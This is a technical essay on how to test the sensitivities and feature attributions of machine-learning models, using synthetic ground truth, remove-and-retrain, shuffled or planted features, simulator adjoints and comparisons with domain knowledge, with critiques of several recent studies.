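Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and testing it by running the model. If the question is how one patient's predicted risk would change after losing ten kilograms, with the other inputs fixed, one extra prediction answers it. It takes more work to find out whether any change up to a size δ would move the output by at least ε. If the slope is never steeper than L, a bump of height ε must be at least 2ε/L wide, so random tests will eventually hit it. Bilodeau and colleagues give the probability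 of detecting it with n tests as

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tests have a 92% chance of detecting the response. The test gives no false positives when the output is constant. If ten features can change at once, a 90% chance of detection takes roughly 20,000 tests, and the number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

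## Testing sensitivities where the true answer is known

When a sensitivity looks wrong, either the explanation method or the model may be at fault. Suppose the target equals x₁, and a network fitted to noisy rows has learned x₁ + 0.25x₂, where x₂ is irrelevant and both columns have a standard deviation of 1. The gradient is (1, 0.25), so x₂ gets a fifth of the total sensitivity. This describes the network correctly, even though x₂ has no effect on the target. A method that returned (1, 0) would match the process that generated the data but hide the network's error. Anyone who tests explanations against a known answer therefore has to decide whether that answer describes the trained model or the process that generated the data.

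Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, draw this distinction and test explanations against the model's behavior. They trained a small network on a table with three features, each taking values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. For each row, they lowered one feature by one step and took the change in the network's output as that feature's true importance. On a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match, plain gradients scored 0.98 and the other five methods scored between 0.56 and 0.78.

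This result follows almost directly from the definition of the derivative, because the change over such a small step is nearly the derivative times the step. Integrated gradients, which scored 0.64, explains the difference from a baseline of zero, so the test compared it with a quantity it isn't meant to estimate. The experiment does show that this network had few sharp kinks within a step of the rows, since kinks would have made the actual change differ from the derivative times the step.

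*AttributionLab* (2023) designs the network as well as the data, because even a network with 100% accuracy may not have learned the rule that generated the labels. If the researchers choose the weights, they know what the network computes. However, a method that does well on designed networks could still do badly on trained ones.

### A benchmark with 20 features

In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) tested five methods on simulated tables, where the true answer was known from the process that generated the data. Each table had 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. A formula gave each class a score, and the label was the class with the highest score after noise was added.

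| Task | Scores of the three classes | Irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Three weighted sums of x₀ to x₄ | 15 |
| Sparse nonlinear | sin(x₀) + x₁²; x₂x₃ + x₄; cos(x₀ + x₁) + x₃² | 15 |
| Interaction | x₀x₁ + x₂; x₃x₄ + x₅; x₀x₃ + x₁x₄ | 14 |

Katakam trained a ReLU network on 80% of the rows and repeated everything with four random seeds, each with a new table and a new network.

The simplest method in the comparison, input times gradient, multiplies each feature's value by its derivative. Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, first multiplies the gradient by the gradient outer-product matrix M, computed over the training rows. It keeps only the eigenvectors of M whose eigenvalues exceed 1% of the largest. If M_K is the matrix rebuilt from those eigenvectors, the score for feature j is

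e_j = (x_j − mean of x_j) × (M_K ∇f(x))_j.

The reasoning is that directions where the gradient is often large carry the signal, and directions where it is always small are mostly noise. All five methods then take absolute values and scale them to add up to 1. The table shows the share each method put on irrelevant features.

| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
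| SHAP | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Input times gradient | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Spreading the scores evenly over all 20 features would put 0.75 of the total score on the irrelevant ones in the first two tasks and 0.70 in the third. LIME did little better than an even spread on the interaction task. AGOP-IxG also had the highest rank correlation with the truth on every task, although its lead over SHAP on the sparse task was only 0.516 to 0.511. AGOP-IxG took at most a tenth of a second per table, compared with about 33 seconds for SHAP.

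### What the benchmark measures

In all three tasks, the true answer for a feature is its distance from its mean times the derivative of the true score. The features are standardised, so applying this formula to the network's score gives input times gradient. That method would have made no errors if the true answer had been computed from the network's score. Its 0.30 on the linear task therefore measures how much the network's slopes depended on irrelevant features.

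The irrelevant features were useful to the networks because the networks fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. Fitting a wrong label requires telling its row apart from its neighbours, and irrelevant features help with that. A classifier that had learned only the true scores would disagree with the wrong labels, so perfect training accuracy does not show, as Katakam claims, that label noise caused all the errors on new rows. If the features in the interaction task are independent and standard normal, the noise changes about 11% of the labels, and the best possible classifier would be right on about 89% of new rows. The network, which had memorised more than 400 wrong training labels, was right on 84%.

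Katakam scored the methods only on rows that the network classified correctly, because the network may have used other features to reach a wrong answer. This restriction doesn't solve the problem, since a network can also rely on irrelevant features when its answer is right.

The choice of truth also puts some methods at a disadvantage. For example, if the score is x₀x₁ + x₂ and a row has all three features equal to 1, with feature means of 0, input times derivative gives each feature 1, or a third of the total. Shapley values split the product equally between x₀ and x₁, so those two features get a quarter of the total each and x₂ gets half. The test would count SHAP's shares as wrong even if the network had learned the formula perfectly and SHAP had calculated its values without error.

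The true answer also uses only the winning class's score. As with raw logits, this means a feature that adds the same amount to every class's score would count as important, even though it could never affect which class wins.

It is also unclear why AGOP-IxG did so well. Katakam credits the removal of low-eigenvalue directions. In the run Katakam gives numbers for, the method kept 2 of 20 directions on the linear task, 12 on the sparse task and 19 on the interaction task. Removing one direction can hardly explain the improvement on the interaction task, so most of it probably came from reweighting the other 19.

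Reweighting shrinks the share of every weak feature, even if it is relevant. Suppose two features have mean-square sensitivities of 4 and 0.25, and the off-diagonal entry of M is zero. At a row where the gradient is (2, 0.5), multiplying by M gives (8, 0.125). If both features are equally far from their means, the weaker one's share falls from 20% to 1.5%. When the off-diagonal entry is not zero, a feature can get a share even at a row where its derivative is zero.

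AGOP-IxG is therefore best understood as a way to estimate which features matter in the data from a network that has partly learned noise. The results are encouraging for that purpose, at least for tables with many irrelevant features. Katakam also suggests using it to tell customers why they were refused credit, but it could mislead them. If the lender's network relied on an irrelevant feature, the customer should be told, and AGOP-IxG tends to remove that information.

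### Removing features and retraining

The true sensitivities are unknown for real tables, so researchers often test a ranking by removing the top features and measuring how far accuracy falls. Running the original model on the altered rows is unreliable because it was not trained on such rows, and its accuracy may fall even if the missing features were irrelevant. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove and retrain (ROAR) to address this problem. The researcher replaces the top features with a fixed value in both the training and the test rows, trains a new model from scratch and measures its accuracy.

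The paper checked this on simulated data with 16 features, four of them informative, using a ranking that wrongly put the other 12 first. The retrained model's accuracy stayed the same until 75% of the features were gone, which correctly showed that the ranking was bad.

As the paper acknowledges, a drawback of retraining is that the new model is not the one being explained. Correlated columns can make up for a removed one, as they can when an analyst removes a column from TabPFN's context, so the result reflects the data more than the original model. Removing features at several levels helps, because accuracy should fall when the last of the correlated columns is removed.

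Katakam applied the test to two real tables, one for predicting whether people have high incomes (45,222 rows and 104 features) and one for predicting credit card defaults (30,000 rows and 23 features). Features were removed in steps, up to 50% of them, and a larger fall in accuracy means a better ranking. Averaged over those steps, accuracy on the income table fell from 81.5% with all features to between 78.8% and 80.1%, depending on the method. On the credit table it fell from 77.4% to between 74.9% and 76.7%. Of the five methods, AGOP-IxG came last on the income table and third on the credit table.

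Katakam concludes that all five methods found comparably important features. The results fit that conclusion, but they would also fit five rankings that were hardly better than chance, because the experiment included no random ranking for comparison. Accuracy was also not very informative on the credit table, because about 78% of those customers did not default, so always predicting "no default" would have done as well as the network.

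Another weakness of the income table is that it splits each categorical variable, such as marital status, into 0/1 columns, one per category. If the test removes only the "married" column, a new model can still tell that someone is married because the other marital status columns are all 0. Removing all of a variable's columns at once would avoid this. With four of the five rankings, accuracy rose slightly after the first removals, which suggests that the network had been overfitting to some of the removed columns. Katakam attributes the rise to correlated columns taking over, but they could at best make up for the loss.

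Other researchers have criticised the test more generally. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking methods by this test alone, because the results partly reflect the structure of the data, regardless of how good the model or the explanation is. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that several studies have found problems with replacing removed features with a fixed value. One problem is that when different rows lose different features, the new model can learn something about the label from which cells were filled. Katakam's version avoids this by removing the same columns from every row.

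### When the signal moves between columns

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) made remove and retrain more informative by keeping features instead of removing them. It trained one new model on only the pixels with the largest gradients in each image and another on only those with the smallest, then subtracted the second model's accuracy from the first's. A random ranking gives a difference of zero on average, which serves as the baseline. For ordinary networks on two of the four image collections, the model trained on the pixels with the smallest gradients was more accurate when each model kept less than 40% of the pixels.

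To find out why, the researchers built images from two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block held a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other held a pattern that was the same for both classes. Networks classified these images with 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction. Yet the gradients were large on both blocks. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients were large only there. The researchers called the first result feature leakage, because the gradient for one image also marks places where other images have their digit.

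In a simplified, tabular version of the problem, each row has ten columns. One of the first five, chosen at random, holds the label, which is +1 or −1, and the other nine columns hold 0. The researchers proved that, for a very wide network with one hidden layer, there is an optimal classifier whose gradient is equally large on all of the first five columns and zero on the last five.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the gradient is meant to show. The sum of the first five columns classifies every row correctly, and its derivative with respect to each of those columns is 1. That is the right sensitivity, because changing any of the five would change the sum. It only fails to show which column holds the signal in a particular row. Multiplying the derivative by the input would show that here, because the other four columns contain 0. The failure is more serious in the image experiment,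 because a large change to the pattern had no effect on the predictions.

Networks with adversarial training did much better in all these experiments. They were trained on inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes, so they learned to ignore small changes that shouldn't matter. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They proved that a model's gradient lies along the directions in which the data vary if and only if the model ignores small random changes in all other directions.

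Penalising the squared length of the gradient during training encourages this. The network needs some slope along the directions in which the data vary to predict well, so shrinking the slope there can reduce accuracy. In the other directions, the penalty can remove the slope without reducing accuracy on the training rows. For two identical columns, it would favour equal weights, as a ridge penalty does.

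Srinivas and colleagues found that image classifiers trained with a weak penalty were accurate but had disorderly gradients. With a moderate penalty, the classifiers stayed accurate and their gradients resembled those of a separate model of what the images look like. With a strong penalty, both accuracy and the gradients got worse. They also added an uninformative letter "A" to images of digits. All the networks responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger with adversarial training.

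They also state a theorem that the best possible classifier has no gradient on the uninformative part of the input. This can't hold in general if "uninformative" only means unrelated to the class. The suppressor variable in the section on correlated inputs was unrelated to the class, yet the best classifier gave it a weight of −7.03. The theorem seems to hold only if the uninformative part is also independent of the rest of the input. Such independence is plausible for a letter pasted into an image, but less so for the columns of a table.

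An analyst with tabular data can still try a gradient penalty and increase it until accuracy on new rows starts to fall. The sensitivities then describe the penalised network, so they are useful for auditing only if that network is the one in use.

### Comparing a network with a simulator

Physical simulations can provide true derivatives for a realistic problem. In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) simulated a layer of fluid heated from below and cooled from above, so that warm plumes rise and cool ones sink. The fluid's state is a temperature and two velocities at each point of a 128 × 64 grid, or 24,576 numbers.

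The true derivatives came from an adjoint model. A simulator advances the state in small steps, x₁ = F(x₀), x₂ = F(x₁) and so on. The adjoint works backwards through the same steps. It starts with λ_N, the derivative of the chosen output with respect to the final state, and applies

λ_k = F′(x_k)ᵀ λ_{k+1}

at each step, where F′(x_k)ᵀ is the transposed Jacobian of F. When it reaches the start, λ₀ holds the derivative of the output with respect to every number in the initial state. This is the backward pass of the first section, applied to the equations of physics instead of a network.

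The researchers trained four networks of different designs to predict the fluid's next state from its current one, using 50 simulated runs and the same loss and training schedule. Each network then forecast 100 steps ahead on 20 new runs, and its average error stayed below about 12% of the size of the true state. The researchers took gradients of the average temperature in a small region 20 steps ahead.

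Chen and colleagues compared the network's gradients with the true ones using cosine similarity and relative error. Cosine similarity measures whether two gradients have the same pattern, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for no relation. Relative error is the length of the difference between the network's gradient and the true one, divided by the length of the true one.

| Network | Rank by forecast error | Mean cosine similarity | Mean relative error |
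|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | 0.3 | about 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | 0.3 | about 2 |

The second-best forecaster was among the worst on gradients. Three of the four networks had an average relative error above 1 in their gradients, which is worse than setting every gradient to zero. The results were similar for other regions and for forecasts further ahead.

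The researchers also changed the initial state by small but finite amounts and reran the networks. Each network's gradient correctly predicted how its own forecast would change, so the errors in the gradients came from the networks' errors about the fluid. This matters because forecasters often want to know how an error in today's measurements will affect the forecast. The networks with poor gradients also mispredicted the effects of these finite changes, and the four networks ranked in the same order for every size of change.

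Chen and colleagues point out that training on forecast errors constrains a network's derivatives only indirectly. Neighbouring points in a fluid have similar temperatures, much like correlated columns in a table, so the training runs include no cases where one point changes and its neighbours stay the same. The networks' designs probably matter too, but the researchers say they would need further experiments to separate the effect of design from that of other differences, such as the number of parameters.

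The experiment shows that a low prediction error is not enough to trust a model's gradients, even with plenty of clean data and no label noise. Accuracy may still be a useful hint, since the network with the best forecasts also had the best gradients. The experiment tested only four networks on one kind of flow, so it cannot show how often accurate models have poor gradients.

### Adding irrelevant columns

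Most tables don't come from a simulator, but an analyst can add columns whose true sensitivity is zero. Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) did this on 42 real regression tables in *Architecture Alignment with Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*. They copied the feature columns and shuffled the rows of the copy, keeping the values within each row together. The copied columns have realistic values and the same correlations with one another as the originals, but they carry no information about the target. The researchers added up to seven such columns for each original column.

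The effect differed greatly between tabular foundation models. With seven irrelevant columns for each original column, the share of variance explained fell by a median of 0.071 for TabDPT and 0.001 for TabPFN version 2. Zhao and colleagues also shuffled one irrelevant column at a time among the query rows and measured how much the predictions changed. TabDPT's predictions changed more on all 42 tables, and the median change was more than 8.5 times as large. Both models responded about ten times more strongly to the original columns, so TabDPT wasn't simply more responsive to everything.

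Part of the difference may come from how the models represent a table. TabDPT turns each row into a single vector, while TabPFN version 2 keeps features separate, individually or in small groups. Zhao and colleagues trained simplified versions of both designs on the same simulated tasks. The design that keeps features separate did much better when only one of ten features mattered, and the two performed almost equally when all ten did.

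The same columns can provide a noise level for averaged sensitivities. Suppose a table has 20 features. The analyst adds 100 shuffled columns, refits the model and computes the mean absolute sensitivity per standard deviation for each of the 120 columns. A real feature that scores below many of the shuffled ones has no clear effect in this model. Scoring above all of them is good evidence of an effect but not proof, because even if all 20 real features were irrelevant, one of them would have the highest score about one time in six.

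Refitting a tabular foundation model only means adding the shuffled columns to the context and query rows, with a separate shuffle for each. The test has two limits. Extra columns can change the model, and TabDPT responded less to relevant features as Zhao and colleagues added more extra columns. Shuffled columns are unrelated to the real ones, so they cannot act as suppressors or stand in for a correlated feature. A model that passes the test can still have misleading sensitivities because of suppression or correlation among its real features.

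### Shuffling the target

Instead of adding columns, the analyst can shuffle the target among the rows and retrain the model. No feature now has any real relation to the target, so an explanation that stays the same cannot have come from what the model learned about the target. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* describes earlier tests of this kind on image classifiers. Plain gradients passed, but input times gradient and integrated gradients looked much the same after researchers randomised the labels or the model. A likely reason is that both methods multiply by the input, so the outline of the picture appears in the result whatever the network has learned.

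The sensitivities need not fall to zero after shuffling. In a linear regression with 100 rows, a few unrelated standardised columns and a target with a standard deviation of 1, chance alone gives slopes of about 0.1. A large network that memorises the shuffled labels can have steeper slopes than one that has learned a real pattern. The analyst should repeat the shuffle, say 20 times, stop training by the same rule as for the real model, and compare both the size of each feature's sensitivity and its share of the total. If the features rank similarly on the real and shuffled targets, the ranking probably reflects the scales of the columns or the design of the model.

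Passing this test shows only that the explanation depends on the target. A suppressor would pass it easily, as would one of two identical columns that had received all the weight by chance.

### Planting an effect of known size

The opposite approach is to add an effect and check whether the sensitivities recover it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modified existing datasets so that they knew which features a model should use. They tested three kinds of explanation, including saliency maps, and found several deficiencies in them. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) built images and models for which the relative importance of features was known, and found that some methods were more likely than others to rate unimportant features as important.

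For a table with a numeric target, planting an effect takes one line of code. The analyst adds c × x_j to the target in every row. Since

E[y + c x_j | x] = E[y | x] + c x_j,

the true derivative with respect to x_j rises by exactly c at every row, and all the other derivatives stay the same. This is true even if x_j is correlated with other columns and nobody knows the original relationship. Adding c × x_j × x_k instead raises the true mixed derivative by c, which tests the interaction measures.

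Comparing a model's sensitivities before and after adding a known effect to the target can be far too easy a test if both fits use the same rows. In ordinary least squares, adding c × x_j to the target changes the coefficient of x_j by exactly c and leaves the others unchanged, even if all the original coefficients are mostly noise. This happens because the two fits have identical errors, which cancel when the coefficients are subtracted. Fitting the two models to different halves of the table prevents this.

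A more thorough version replaces the whole target. The analyst fits a smooth model, treats its predictions as the truth, and adds fresh noise of a realistic size to create a new target. For a classifier, the analyst draws new labels from the predicted probabilities. The analyst then trains a second model on this target and compares its derivatives with those of the first. This shows how well the procedure recovers sensitivities with the real columns, correlations and number of rows. If the second model divides the weight between two correlated columns differently from the first, the original division can't be trusted either. The test may overstate how well the procedure works when the real relationship is less smooth than the first model, for instance because it contains thresholds.

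Planted effects can also test whether gradients help correct a model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes work by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, who penalised a model's gradients on inputs that people had marked as irrelevant. The resulting models were accurate without relying on those inputs. An analyst could plant a misleading column that predicts the target in the training rows but not in the test rows, then penalise the prediction's derivative with respect to that column. If accuracy on the test rows recovers, the derivative was measuring something the model used.

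## Testing sensitivities against domain knowledge

A planted effect tests the method, but it can't show whether the sensitivities to the original columns are right. Specialists' knowledge of the subject may be the only outside check on those. That check is useful only if the sensitivities could fail it. Often they can't, because the analyst looks at the results first and then thinks of reasons for them.

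*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how convincing it is to people) from its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, also treats agreement with human expectations as a separate requirement. If an analyst finds reasons for an explanation after seeing it, those reasons show only that it is plausible.

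### Writing the expectations down first

Ideally, a specialist who has not seen any results writes down the expectations, along with what would count against each one. For a model of house prices, the list might include:

| Kind of expectation | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | The price rises with floor area | A signed mean clearly below zero |
| Zero effect | A randomly assigned reference number changes nothing | An effect above 500 dollars per standard deviation |
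| Magnitude | An extra square metre adds 1,000 to 4,000 dollars | An average outside this range |
| Interacting pair | A garden adds more in cities than in villages | An equal or smaller effect in cities |

The derivative measures how the prediction changes when one column changes and the others stay fixed, so the specialist has to judge the effect of that same change. Houses with more bedrooms usually cost more, but if the floor area stays the same, an extra bedroom makes the rooms smaller. The specialist should therefore be asked which of two houses would cost more if they differed only in the number of bedrooms.

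If a feature is expected to have zero effect, the test needs a tolerance around zero, because a small, noisy table is compatible with a zero effect for almost any feature. The expectation is met only if the whole bootstrap interval lies within the tolerance. A feature unrelated to the target may still have a nonzero effect, because the best model may use it as a suppressor, to remove noise from another feature.

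Specialists can rarely predict the size of a sensitivity, but sometimes physics determines it. Kinetic energy depends on mass and speed, and the only form consistent with its units is E = C × m × v². Whatever the constant C is, a 1% rise in mass must raise the prediction by 1%, and a 1% rise in speed must raise it by about 2%.

*Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of knowledge to make a testable prediction. A formula with n inputs whose units involve k independent dimensions depends on only n − k dimensionless combinations of those inputs, apart from a factor fixed by the units. If a model exploited units, its error should therefore follow the number of combinations rather than the number of columns. In tests of four tabular foundation models and six other models on data from 316 equations, the error followed the number of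 columns. TabPFN-3 had its biggest lead on the 26 problems with no dimensionless combinations, but Tenachi and colleagues didn't take this as evidence that it exploited units, because all 26 were simple power laws, which might be easier for other reasons.

### How many matches chance would give

With 20 features there are 190 pairs. Suppose specialists name 19 of them as likely interactions, and the analyst counts how many are among the model's 15 strongest. If the top 15 were a random draw, the probability of exactly k matches would be

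P(k) = C(19, k) × C(171, 15 − k) / C(190, 15),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. This gives:

| Matches in the top 15 | Probability by chance |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 81% |
| At least 2 | 46% |
| At least 3 | 18% |
| At least 4 | 5% |
| At least 5 | 1% |

Two matches may sound like support for the model, but a random ranking does as well nearly half the time.

The formula assumes that every set of 15 pairs is equally likely, but real interaction scores often cluster around a few features. Suppose the 19 named pairs are all the pairs that include age, and the model's top 15 pairs all share one feature. If that feature is age, all 15 match. The formula puts the probability of this at practically zero, yet it would happen one time in 20 if the dominant feature were chosen at random. The analyst can get a fairer estimate by keeping the model's scores, shuffling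 the feature names a thousand times and counting the matches each time. If some columns are nearly identical, the analyst should merge them before shuffling.

Guessing gets at least eight out of ten signs right 5.5% of the time. But guessing is a low standard, because a plain linear regression might get nine right. If it does, nine matches from a neural network are no evidence that the network has learned more than the regression.

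### The two matches in TFM-Retouche

*TFM-Retouche* reports matches with domain knowledge but not how many to expect by chance. Its adapter slightly changes a row's features before they reach a frozen tabular foundation model. The researchers trained the adapter to predict bankruptcy from 94 financial ratios of Taiwanese companies and ranked the pairs of ratios by the size of their mixed second derivatives. They report that two of the top 15 pairs matched the finance literature.

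The paper counted a pair of ratios as a match if both had appeared as separate terms in a named study of bankruptcy. Ratios can appear as separate terms without interacting, so these studies give no reason to expect an interaction. One match paired a company's debt ratio with its size, both of which are in James Ohlson's 1980 model. The other paired profitability with working capital relative to equity, which the paper places only within the "family" of variables in Edward Altman's 1968 score. The paper also cites a 2000 study that did add products of ratios to its model, which is the kind of evidence the comparison needed, but the pairs in that study differ from the ones the adapter ranked highest.

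The chance level depends on how many of the 4,371 possible pairs would have counted, a number the paper doesn't give. If the studies had used ten of the 94 ratios together, 45 pairs would count, and a random top 15 would contain at least two of those pairs 1% of the time. This rises to 14% with 20 such ratios and 45% with 30.

Near-copies further increase the number of acceptable pairs. The table has six versions of profitability and five of leverage, so if any version counts, one documented pair becomes 30. In one substitution the researchers describe, the textbook pair of quick ratio and interest expense had a small derivative, while the closely related pair of cash to total assets and interest expense had one of the largest. They reasonably expect an adapter of this kind to choose one version of each quantity, but an analyst who accepts substitutes also has to include them in the chance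 calculation.

The derivatives don't describe the predictions either. The researchers summed the outputs of the adapter's inner block and differentiated the sum. They did this for one member of an ensemble, at one point, the average of the test rows. If the block adds the product ab to one output and subtracts it from another, the sum shows no interaction. If the foundation model doesn't use one of the outputs, an interaction in that output doesn't affect the prediction.

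The paper acknowledges several of these limits. It says the matches are not evidence that the network identified the documented variables, and claims only that people can inspect the adapter's weights.

### Reading the results first

Beaglehole and colleagues interpreted xRFM's gradient outer-product matrices on four real datasets and found "sensible features" in all four, but they did not say beforehand which features would not have been sensible.

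One dataset covers house prices in Californian districts and has eight features. Longitude had the largest diagonal entry, and the researchers point out that beaches and major cities are mostly in the west, where homes may cost more. Other results would have been just as easy to explain. *Optimised Support Vector Regression for California Housing Price Prediction* (2026) reports that median income has the strongest correlation with price, at 0.69. HiDimStat's *Pitfalls of Permutation Feature Importance (PFI) on the California Housing Dataset*, a guide to a software library, describes income and the two geographic coordinates as plausible top features. A feature chosen at random from the eight would be one of those three 38% of the time, and it is easy to think of reasons why the age of the houses or the number of rooms might come first too.

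The diagonal entries are also unsigned, because they are mean squares. A model in which prices rose towards the desert could have the same entry for longitude. A better test would be to predict that the signed sensitivity to longitude is negative, since longitude falls towards the west, and that it shrinks when the analyst adds distance from the coast as a column and refits the model. If the sensitivity stayed the same, the coast would probably not explain it.

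A ranking with plausible features at the top can still be wrong further down. HiDimStat's guide added a ninth column to the housing table, the sum of three other columns plus noise, which had no information about prices beyond what the other columns already provided. The guide then trained a neural network and used permutation importance, which shuffles a column and measures how much the error grows. The top features were plausible, but the added column also came out as important. The network may have relied on that column, but the ranking would mislead anyone who wanted to know what predicts house prices.

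*Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) found that average household size interacts strongly with latitude and longitude in the same housing data. It calls this "remarkable" and presents it as a discovery about local housing markets. If we treat expected results as confirmation of the method and unexpected results as discoveries, no result can count against the method.

xRFM's reading of breast biopsies has the same problem. The most important feature, the number of concave points, agrees with earlier medical research. A less familiar result was that concavity and the standard error of compactness had opposite effects on the prediction. Beaglehole and colleagues suggest from this that benign cells have less uniform compactness than malignant ones. That is a claim about the average difference between the two groups, whereas a gradient holds the other measurements fixed. Comparing the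 two averages would test the claim directly.

For the forest data, the matrix highlighted elevation, distance to roads and distance to points where wildfires had started. Beaglehole and colleagues suggest that roads and fires affect which trees can grow.

But the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Covertype* (1998), which describes the data, says that the four forest areas had minimal human disturbance and that their tree cover results more from ecological processes than from forest management. A direct effect of roads therefore seems less likely. Distance to a road also indicates roughly where a plot is, and the model may be using it as a coordinate. If so, the model's sensitivity to that distance should shrink when the analyst adds real coordinates and refits the model.

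One could use the same description to predict sensitivities in advance. Spruce and fir dominate the area that is probably the highest, while ponderosa pine, Douglas fir and cottonwood grow in the lowest. The log odds of spruce and fir against ponderosa pine should rise with elevation, and a fall would be evidence against the model. xRFM's matrix can't show whether they rise or fall, because its diagonal doesn't record the signs of the gradients and it averages over the classes.

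In the New York taxi data, which are about tips, pickup location was important in one of xRFM's groups of trips and less so in another. Beaglehole and colleagues present this as an example of features that matter locally. Their benchmark lists the data as nyc-taxi-green-dec-2016. According to the dataset's page on OpenML, a public library of datasets (*nyc-taxi-green-dec-2016*, 2022), the people who prepared the table removed the fare and the trip distance to make the location columns more important. Location may therefore matter mainly because it stands in for the fare. Putting the fare back would test this.

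Beaglehole and colleagues also report that in one group the fare code and a transport tax had opposite effects on the predicted tip. According to OpenML, the metered rate in use triggers the tax automatically. The two columns therefore don't vary independently, so the data may provide little evidence about the effect of changing one while the other stays fixed.

### Sensitivities of an El Niño forecast

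Chen and colleagues, who compared networks with a simulator of convection, also studied a network for which no true gradients were available. The network, CTEFNet, forecasts El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years. It takes maps of nine quantities over the previous 12 months, including sea surface temperature and wind stress (the force of the wind on the water), and predicts an index of sea surface temperature in part of the equatorial Pacific for the next 24 months. Its forecasts are useful up to 20 months ahead.

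The researchers calculated the gradient of the predicted index for 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021. They averaged it over each event, from November for as long as the observed index stayed above 0.5, and then across events. They kept only the map points where the mean gradient differed from zero at the 5% significance level. The main patterns remained when they left out any one event, including each of the three extreme ones. When they changed temperature and wind by finite amounts in three ocean regions, the forecasts changed almost exactly as the gradients predicted.

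These checks test only the network's behavior, so a network can pass them all without having learned anything about El Niño. Suppose an untrained network added up its inputs with random weights. Its gradient would be the same for every event, so the mean gradient would differ from zero at every point, with no variation between events. Leaving out an event would change nothing, and the gradients would exactly predict the effects of finite changes to the inputs.

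The significance test also covers a grid of 21,600 points, including land, so a 5% threshold would mark about 1,000 of them as significant on each map even if the true average gradient were zero everywhere. Neighbouring points are correlated, so these false positives could form patches that look like meaningful regions.

The comparison with known precursors of El Niño is the only check that uses outside knowledge. From about nine months ahead, the predicted index rose with warmer water in the eastern Pacific and stronger westerly winds over the tropical Pacific. This fits the Bjerknes feedback, in which warm water in the east weakens the trade winds, which lets more warm water move east. The index also rose with cooler water in the tropical North Atlantic and, closer to the event, in the eastern Indian Ocean, and earlier research supports both links.

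Writing down the expected signs in advance would have been particularly useful for La Niña, the cool phase. Chen and colleagues report that its gradients had broadly reversed signs. This makes sense if they differentiated the strength of the cooling. If they differentiated the index itself, the reversal conflicts with the known physics, because the feedback amplifies both warming and cooling, so warmer water in the east should raise the index in both phases.

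The researchers describe their result as "consistency with established dynamics rather than direct validation". In the convection experiment, the simulator gave the true value of every entry in the gradient, but El Niño theory gives only signs, regions and approximate timing. If every entry were twice its true value, the gradient would still agree with the theory, even though its relative error would be 1, the same as for a gradient of all zeros.

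The comparison wasn't blind either, because an earlier paper by some of the same researchers had already interpreted this network's gradients. That paper is also the only source they cite for one of the mechanisms, the one involving winds over the tropical Atlantic. They don't count the significant regions that lack a known mechanism, or the known precursors that the gradients missed. Even so, this is much better evidence than the readings of xRFM, because the theory predicts where, when and in which direction the index should respond, and the network could have been wrong about any of these.

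### Finding the cause of a mismatch

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) warns against scoring explanations by their agreement with prior knowledge, because that knowledge is independent of the model. If a model has learned something implausible, a faithful explanation will look implausible too. A mismatch may therefore come from the explanation, the model, the data or the expert.

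Suppose a specialist expects an extra bathroom to raise a house's price, but the average sensitivity is −3,000 dollars. Different observations would point to different causes:

| What may be wrong | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The explanation | Adding a bathroom to every row raises the model's predictions |
| The model | Predictions do fall, but a model forced to rise with bathrooms predicts new sales equally well |
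| The data | The forced model predicts worse, but the effect becomes positive in more reliable sales records |
| The expert | The negative effect persists in several independently collected tables, among houses that are otherwise alike |

Testing the explanation first makes sense because it takes only a few extra predictions, while testing the model requires retraining. If a model with a positive effect and one with a negative effect predict equally well, the table can't determine the effect's sign, and the analyst should say so.

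Errors in the data are harder to find because every accurate model will reproduce them. OpenML notes that the taxi table includes only credit-card trips because the records leave out tips for most other kinds of payment. A model trained on all trips could learn that passengers who pay cash hardly ever tip. It would predict new records well and its sensitivities would be stable, but a taxi driver would know that the conclusion was wrong.

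An expert who disagrees with a gradient may also be correctly answering a different question. In the bedroom example, someone who expects a positive effect may be thinking of bigger houses. If that explains the disagreement, refitting the model without floor area should make the sign positive.

Analysts should check the matches as carefully as the mismatches. Suppose a method assigns ten signs at random, so five match domain knowledge on average. If the analyst reruns only the five mismatches with different settings, and the new signs are also random, another 2.5 will match on average. The score rises from 50% to 75%, although the signs are still random.

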